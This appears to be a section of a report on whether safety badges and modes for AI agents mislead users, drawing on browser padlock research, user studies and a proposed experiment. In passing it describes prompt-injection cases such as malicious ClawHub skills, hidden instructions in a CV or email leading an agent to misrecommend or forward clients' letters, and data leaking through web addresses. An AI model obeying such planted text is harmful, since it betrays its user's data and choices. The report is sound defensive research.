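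A review can also go out of date, because developers run connectors on their own servers and can change the tools the day after Anthropic tests them. Anthropic says in its directory policy that it conducts ongoing reviews as well as initial ones, but it cannot inspect code it doesn't hold. A certificate authority has the same difficulty with a website whose contents change after it issues the certificate.

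OpenClaw, an agent that people can extend with downloadable "skills", is better placed to check for changes because its marketplace, ClawHub, holds the files. A malicious skill can use the agent's tools and its user's data. TechInformed reports that VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, had found hundreds of malicious skills. The security company Snyk had examined 3,984 skills and found that 283 of them (7%) had critical flaws that exposed passwords or similar secrets.

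OpenClaw began to scan skills in February 2026, as The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes. OpenClaw explains the procedure:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into one bundle and computes a fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the files.
2. It looks the fingerprint up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed that exact bundle, ClawHub uses the existing verdict.
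3. Otherwise it uploads the bundle. A language model at VirusTotal reads the instructions and the code and reports what the skill actually does, such as downloading other programs or handling sensitive data.
4. ClawHub approves the skill automatically if the verdict is "benign", adds a warning if it is "suspicious", and blocks the download if it is "malicious".
5. It scans every active skill again each day.

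ClawHub shows the result on the skill's page with a link to the full report, so a careful user can see the basis for the verdict. Few of the browser security indicators covered in this report gave users anything as informative in one click.

OpenClaw calls the scan "not a silver bullet" and tells users that a clean result doesn't mean a skill is safe. A virus scanner compares files with known malicious software, but a skill can do harm through a few sentences of ordinary English that cause the agent to misbehave. VirusTotal's language model looks for such sentences, but it is also a model reading a stranger's text, so it might miss a well-hidden instruction. The scan mainly looks for malice, so it may also pass a skill whose honest author has been careless with passwords.

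### The marks compared

The table covers the marks and modes as of late 2026, except that Google's may have changed since Google fixed the flaw. The last column lists mistakes a reasonable user could make, not ones researchers have measured.

| Mark or mode | Who awards or sets it | Condition checked | Does software enforce it? | What a user might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Elevated Risk" label | OpenAI | OpenAI judges that safeguards do not yet fully address the feature's risks | No, though separate settings can limit some features | Features without the label are free of prompt injection |
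| Lockdown Mode | The user or an administrator | The setting is on | Yes for the listed features; in company accounts, apps depend on the administrator | Hidden instructions cannot affect answers, or Codex has the same protection |
| Copilot's green shield | Microsoft | The user has signed in with an account that has enterprise data protection | Partly; some promises rest on contract alone | Answers are accurate, nobody at work can read the chat, or every agent follows the same terms |
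| Codex's default sandbox | OpenAI | Commands stay within the project and off the network | Yes, through the operating system | Codex can trust whatever it reads |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Anthropic, by default on many plans | A second model judges the action acceptable | Software blocks what the model rejects, but the model can be wrong | Every action that goes ahead is safe |
| Antigravity's secure mode | The user | Commands run in a sandbox with limited network access | Yes, apart from flaws such as the one Google fixed | No attack can get past it |
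| "Verified" check mark on a connector | Anthropic | The tools worked and met the directory policy when Anthropic reviewed them | Hardly; the label affects display and a few features | Anthropic has audited the connector's security and controls later changes |
| "Benign" scan of a skill | ClawHub, using VirusTotal's verdict | The latest scan found nothing suspicious | ClawHub blocks skills with a "malicious" verdict but does not confine the others | The skill is safe to install |

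## How far the browser precedent applies to AI agents

Browser makers dropped their reassuring marks, which suggests that agent makers should do the same. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The padlock and the EV badge did not protect people, and may have made some of them less careful.
2. People would respond to a "protected" or "safe mode" badge on an agent in the same way.
3. Agent makers could warn about the unprotected cases instead, as browsers now do for plain HTTP.
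4. Users would lose nothing useful if the badge went.

If all four premises are true, agent makers should stop using reassuring badges and mark their products' risky states instead. Some of the premises are much stronger than others.

### An ignored badge and a misread one

The first premise merges two findings. People mostly ignored the EV badge, but many noticed the padlock and took it to mean more than it did. Thompson and colleagues found both in one survey. Among people who explained how they felt about logging in to PayPal or HSBC, 16% to 35%, depending on the version of the test, cited the padlock or another sign of HTTPS as a reason for feeling comfortable. At most 2% cited the EV certificate, although the company's name was right beside the padlock.

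Removing a badge that people ignore does no harm and little good, because the badge was mostly just taking up space. A badge that people misread can lead them into risks they would otherwise avoid. The evidence that reassuring marks fail to protect anyone comes mainly from the EV badge, while the evidence that they mislead comes from the padlock, including Google's finding that only 11% of people identified its precise meaning. The first premise, that these marks mislead people and fail to protect them, is therefore sound, but neither mark alone supports both parts.

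An agent badge would probably be more like the padlock than the EV badge. The EV badge could help only visitors who noticed when it was missing. A badge on an agent mode rarely has to expose impostors, since the maker controls the screen it appears on. The user is also likely to read the words "safe mode" when deciding how much to let the agent do. People read too much into the padlock even though it had no words beside it for most of its history, and the word "safe" gives them more to misread.

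Users could still ignore a small permanent mark such as Copilot's green shield, as they did the EV badge. They may look at it in their first week and then stop noticing it.

### What people make of safety marks on AI

The studies described below tested certificates, adjectives and warnings on other AI systems, or warnings on agents. None tested a "protected" or "safe mode" badge on an agent, so they provide only indirect evidence about the second premise.

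In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and choosing how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest. Three groups had an AI adviser. One group was given no assurance about it, another was told it had a certificate from TÜV (a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars), and the third was told that a mathematical proof had shown it worked correctly. A fourth group had a human adviser.

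| AI adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | Average amount entrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| Certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |

Much like the EV badge, the marks did not significantly change trust. The only significant difference was that people with the verified adviser felt they better understood how it worked. That feeling could be a first step towards misreading the marks, because the proof told them hardly anything about how the adviser chose investments.

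The amounts people entrusted did rise in the expected order, and the study was too small to detect a slight effect, so one may exist. The money was imaginary, and the description of the certified adviser included a caveat that certification did not ensure it worked correctly, which seldom appears beside a badge on a real product. Whether the adviser then made or lost money affected people's trust much more than the marks did. If agents are similar, a month without accidents may reassure a user more than any badge.

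A label can change how people feel about a system without changing how they judge what it does. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The "trustworthy" group expected the technology to be easier to use and considered it more benevolent, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they judged particular driving scenarios.

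Older research on web seals gives more direct evidence that people misread them. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which shoppers who saw a seal certifying a shop's business and security practices expected better products. Their review also reports that some studies found seals raised trust and others found no effect, so a designer cannot safely predict whether a new badge will raise trust.

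The closest study to an agent badge tested warnings. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people office and household tasks to do with an AI agent, without telling them that the researchers had compromised it. A hidden note in a CV might make the agent recommend the wrong candidate, for example, or a doctored tool might inflate the price of a journey. Each participant did three of nine tasks and saw one of three kinds of warning:

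| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| An icon and short warning beside every answer | 20% |
| A dialogue box that interrupted suspicious answers | 25% |

Even when a box appeared at the right moment, people reported nothing odd three quarters of the time. People who had seen the icon or the box but missed the attack often said they trusted the agent more afterwards. One explained that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These users took the warning as a sign that somebody was looking after them, so it had the same effect as a reassuring badge.

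This is suggestive evidence for the second premise, with two large gaps. Li and colleagues had no group without warnings, so some of the added trust may have come from using a helpful agent. They also describe three groups of about 100 people but list 183, 60 and 60 in the results, which makes it hard to tell whether the groups were comparable.

A similar reaction appeared in *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a tool that warns chatbot users about risks as they chat. People examined individual answers more critically but kept about the same trust in chatbots overall. In the follow-up, 13 people described the warnings as a reminder, a check, a source of reassurance or a safety net. People who feel reassured in this way may check less, though the closer scrutiny of answers in this study suggests otherwise.

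If a badge raised trust in an agent, people would probably also rely on the agent when they shouldn't. In the experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people accepted wrong advice from an AI assistant more often when they trusted it more, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.78. These correlations were calculated from averages at each level of trust, which usually makes them higher than correlations across individuals, and they do not prove that trust caused people to accept the wrong advice.

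### Do agent users relax when they feel protected?

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels protected, which offsets some or all of the protection. The standard example is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers became more aggressive after seat-belt laws, which cancelled part of the belts' benefit, as summarised in *Alignment Backfire* (2026). *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further and suggests that people use safety technology to return to the level of risk they already accepted. If they always did so, no safeguard would reduce total harm, but the offset in Peltzman's finding, as reported here, was only partial.

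Interviews with agent users suggest that they make similar adjustments. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), how much people checked an agent's work depended on the stakes, their time, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. A "protected" badge could plausibly lower the perceived stakes and raise that confidence. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work with software, participants gave agents more freedom inside a sandbox and wanted to approve anything outside it. This adjustment is sensible because the sandbox provides real protection and they kept checking actions beyond it. But 33.6% of the people surveyed said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, which they attributed to familiarity.

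People may also give an agent more access from the start. Several participants in *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), a study of agents that would manage a person's privacy, implied that they would give such an agent broad access so that it could handle "everything". Its protective purpose was apparently a reason to give it more access, although the agent was still only an idea and participants risked nothing.

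The best behavioural evidence comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the task, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions or publicly announcing that she was travelling. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on those an AI reviewer passed to them, which included all seven excessive ones. People in the third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

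| | Decided every action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who had written their own rules were the most likely to approve each of the seven excessive actions when the agent asked. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how well people were protected.

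This is what one would see if people relaxed after setting up their own protection, though Yan does not claim that they did. The third group was asked only about actions for which they had chosen "ask", so the people most opposed to an action had often already ruled it out and never saw the request. The three designs also differed in several ways, and Yan recruited some of the third group later than everyone else. The lower blocking rate also appeared among the people recruited at the start, so it is better supported than the explanation for it.

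### How much compensation cancels a safeguard

Suppose that in a month an agent takes *n*₀ actions that its user does not check, and that each one causes harm with probability *p*₀. The expected number of harmful actions is *n*₀ × *p*₀. The maker adds a safeguard that cuts the probability to *p*₁, together with a badge, and the user now leaves *n*₁ actions unchecked. Total harm rises if:

*n*₁ × *p*₁ > *n*₀ × *p*₀, or equivalently *n*₁ / *n*₀ > *p*₀ / *p*₁

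If the safeguard cuts harm from 1 in 1,000 actions to 1 in 2,000, the ratio on the right is 2. A user who leaves 1,000 actions a month unchecked can expect one harmful action a month without the safeguard and 0.5 with it. If the badge encourages her to leave 2,000 unchecked, the expected number returns to one, and at 3,000 it rises to 1.5.

The ratio shrinks when the badge covers less than people think. Suppose the original harm is split equally between data theft and accidental deletion, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000, and the safeguard halves only the probability of theft. The total probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 4,000 and the ratio is 1.33, so the user loses the whole benefit once she leaves a third more actions unchecked. If the badge represents no real safeguard, the ratio is 1 and any relaxation increases harm. A misread badge is therefore dangerous even when the safeguard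 is real, because the user relaxes about deletion as well as theft.

Users miss some harmful actions even when they check, which the calculation so far ignores. Suppose a user's agent takes 4,000 actions a month, of which one in 1,000 is harmful without the safeguard. She leaves 1,000 unchecked and catches a share *c* of the harmful ones among the other 3,000. Without the safeguard, she can expect one harm from the unchecked actions and 3 × (1 − *c*) from the checked ones, or 4 − 3*c* in all. If the safeguard halves the risk and she stops checking, she can expect two harms. She is worse off only if 4 − 3*c* is less than 2, meaning she had been catching more than two thirds of the harmful actions among those she checked.

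People in Yan's study who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, and Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At either rate, a safeguard that really halved the risk would reduce harm even if the user stopped checking. This weakens the case against badges, because little is lost when users stop making poor checks.

However, the calculation keeps the number and kind of actions fixed. A user who feels safe may also connect her bank account or give the agent twice as much work, and her old checks don't cover the new risk. She may think the added risk is worthwhile because she gets more done, just as drivers who went faster with seat belts arrived sooner. But if the badge is misleading, she makes that trade-off on false information.

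### What a browser can verify and an agent maker cannot

A browser's checks on a connection either pass or fail, but how safely a model behaves is a matter of degree. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, for example, missed 11% of dangerous commands in one test and 7% of artificial attacks in another. Someone has to decide what error rate counts as "safe", and the error rate may change as attackers learn what works.

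Tausch and colleagues distinguish testing, which tries a system on a limited number of cases and leaves the rest uncertain, from formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every possible input. A proof could show, for instance, that the adviser never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client. But the property has to be precise enough to write as a formula. That is possible for the portfolio rule once somebody has defined "risky" and "cautious", but not for "behaves safely".

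The case against a broad "safe" badge on AI agents is stronger than the case against the padlock, because the badge may be wrong even if people understand it. The padlock showed a true and checkable fact about the connection, but people misunderstood it.

Agent makers also label their own products, while browsers mostly judge other people's sites. A browser maker loses little by marking a page "Not secure", but an agent maker may lose customers by putting a warning on its best feature. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI companies may hesitate to let users limit activities that earn the company money, such as making purchases or viewing advertisements. OpenAI applies its own "Elevated Risk" labels and decides when its safeguards are good enough to remove the labels. Edelman's study of privacy seals found a similar weakness in marks that an issuer sells to the sites it judges.

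An agent's maker can limit what the agent does, for example by removing its tool for sending email, whereas a browser's maker cannot control whether a website's owner is honest. OpenAI says its Lockdown Mode turns some features off entirely where the company cannot give strong guarantees about data. Users have reason to distrust a maker's general praise of a product it wants to sell, but they also have reason to take its specific limits seriously because it controls the product.

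### How many warnings an agent would raise

The third premise depends on how common the unprotected cases are. Browser makers waited until HTTPS was common before they marked every HTTP page, but unprotected cases are still common with agents. Much of what people use agents for is reading web pages and email from strangers, running code and sending data out, and no software can guarantee that all of this is harmless.

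Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and warns the user before each one that its safeguards do not fully cover. All the figures here are assumed:

| Share of actions without full protection | Warnings a day | Warnings a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 420 |
| 5% | 10 | 70 |
| 2% | 4 | 28 |
| 0.07% (1 in 1,400) | 0.14 | 1 |

If 30% of actions lack full protection, a person working an eight-hour day gets a warning every eight minutes. The 2% row is close to Chrome's situation, since Thompson and colleagues put insecure connections at about 1 in 50 page visits. They said that warning about all of them would be quite disruptive. By exempting some connections and remembering users' decisions, Chrome reduced warnings to fewer than one a week for the median user. An agent with no such measures could match that rate only if no more than 1 action in 1,400 lacked full protection.

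An agent could also remember the user's decisions and not repeat the same warning. If nine out of ten warnings repeated an earlier one, the 60 a day would fall to 6, which is still more than 40 times Chrome's median. Remembering decisions is riskier for an agent than for a browser. An HTTP site is unencrypted in the same way on every visit, but a user who lets an agent email a colleague about lunch may not want it to email her the payroll.

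People who face too many permission requests stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving coding agents and users' files, and found that in 80 of them the users had approved actions automatically. Some had turned on a mode that allows everything, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request did not contain enough information for the user to decide. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows whatever code the script contains.

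A rare warning may not help either, if the user cannot easily check the problem it describes. In the study by Li and colleagues, interrupting people worked well where they could see the problem for themselves. The share who noticed something rose from 6.3% with the opening notice to 40% with the dialogue box for cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings, and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Travel and email are among the tasks where a compromised agent can harm its user the most.

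General warnings about an AI's character seem to do even less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI designed to flatter them. Labels that disclosed the flattery reduced trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had limited effect on whether people followed the advice. A label that only identified the system as an AI made no detectable difference.

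The third premise therefore fails for individual actions, at least for now. It is more plausible for settings, because people change them rarely. A warning shown when a user gives an agent access to the whole web appears once, while she can still choose narrower access. OpenAI uses its "Elevated Risk" label in Codex this way. A browser can warn about each insecure connection because few are left, and an agent maker can similarly warn about each change of setting.

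### A label that names an enforced limit

The fourth premise is that users would lose nothing useful if reassuring badges were removed. This is nearly true of a word like "protected", which has only minor uses, such as telling a work account from a personal one. It is false of a label like "Cannot send email", which describes a limit that ordinary software enforces, because users need to know such limits to decide which tasks to give the agent.

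An assistant that sorts a lawyer's inbox might read a message with hidden instructions to forward her clients' letters to a stranger. If the assistant has no means of sending anything, the theft fails even if the model obeys and the lawyer never looks at the label stating this limit. If she does read the label, she can safely stop watching for forwarded mail, but she has no more reason to trust the assistant's summary of a contract.

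The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends limits of this kind, such as preventing an agent from posting to the internet or editing a computer's files. It also warns that people who oversee AI systems tend to trust them too much, which is a reason to prefer limits that do not depend on anyone's attention. Labels stating such limits would suit how some people already think about permissions. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* judged a permission by its scope, the task and the setting, and three preferred agents to stay within a particular file or folder.

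Makers would have to meet some demanding conditions:

- The limit must cover every route. An assistant without an email tool could still send a message through a webmail page in its browser, or with a few lines of code. If only the email tool is off, "Email tool off" is accurate and "Cannot send email" is false.
- Ordinary software must enforce it. Yan built a prototype in which a language model sorted tools into categories from their descriptions, so that a rule such as "never delete" would apply to all of them. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category, and nobody had written those descriptions to deceive it.
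- The label must come from the permissions in force. If an administrator turns email back on, the words should disappear at once.

People might still read too much into a narrow label. In Google's plant shop survey, an accurate statement that the connection was secure reassured many people about the shop itself. Similarly, "Cannot send email" might lead a user to think the agent cannot send data out at all, when it can still do so by putting the data in a web address. Labels that name a missing ability seem less likely to be misread this way than labels that praise a quality, but this is a guess, and nobody appears to have tested it.

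Users also don't often choose firm limits. In Yan's study, all the actions involving private information were excessive, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask" and then approved most of the agent's requests. They could not have known in advance that all these actions would be excessive, and "ask" seemed like the careful choice. If makers want people to benefit from enforced limits, they will probably have to turn off abilities by default for tasks that don't need them, and use the label to explain what is off.

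### An experiment to separate the badge from the safeguard

When a company releases a new safeguard and a badge together, nobody can tell which of them changed the amount of harm. An experiment could separate their effects by randomly assigning participants to four equal groups that get neither, the safeguard alone, the badge alone, or both.

Participants would supervise a simulated agent with an invented mailbox, calendar and set of files. As in Yan's study, every group would see the same scripted actions. Suppose there are 100 actions and 10 are harmful. Five email private data to a stranger, and five delete something the user needs. The safeguard blocks all email to strangers but does not affect deletions, so it stops half of the harmful actions. The badge is the word "Protected" beside the agent's name.

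The researchers would record three things for each person:

1. Permissions granted. Before the agent starts, the participant chooses which accounts it may use and which actions it may take without asking.
2. Actions reviewed. The software records which actions she opens and reads before they go ahead, with emails and deletions counted separately.
3. Harm. This is the number of harmful actions that the agent completes.

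The separate counts would show how people interpret the badge. If they ignore it, the groups with and without it will behave alike. If they understand it, they will review fewer emails but as many deletions as before, provided the researchers have told everyone what the safeguard covers. If they misunderstand it, they will review fewer of both.

The next table assumes that people without the badge leave 40% of actions unreviewed, that people with it leave 60% unreviewed, and that every review catches the harm:

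| | No badge | Badge |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 4 harmful actions | 6 harmful actions |
| Safeguard | 2 harmful actions | 3 harmful actions |

The safeguard alone would have reduced harm from 4 to 2, but the badge cancelled half of that reduction, leaving harm at 3. A company that compared its finished product with the old one would see only the fall from 4 to 3 and might credit the badge with part of it. Deciding whether to show a badge requires the comparison in the bottom row, which needs a group that has the safeguard but doesn't see the badge.

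In the experiment, participants who have the safeguard but no badge may discover it when it blocks something, so the agent should report every action in the same neutral wording and not announce blocks. Participants who have only the badge would be falsely reassured. This puts them in no real danger in a simulation, but the researchers should explain it afterwards. Participants also need something to lose, such as a bonus that shrinks with every harmful action, because people in the 2007 bank study behaved more securely with their own accounts.

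The study would have to be larger than most of those described above. If the badge raised the share of people who turn on automatic approval from 40% to 50%, researchers would need about 385 people with the badge and 385 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With another 385 people, they could also compare the labels "Cannot send email" and "Protected" to test whether the narrower one is harder to misread.

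A study of a safety badge should also run for more than one session. Users may notice a new badge for a day and then stop seeing it, and after a week without accidents they may give the agent more and more to do. Researchers seldom test for this. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of work on AI safety for young people, found no paper that had evaluated a safeguard after users had time to adapt to it. Five short sessions over two weeks would at least show whether the badge's effect was growing or wearing off.
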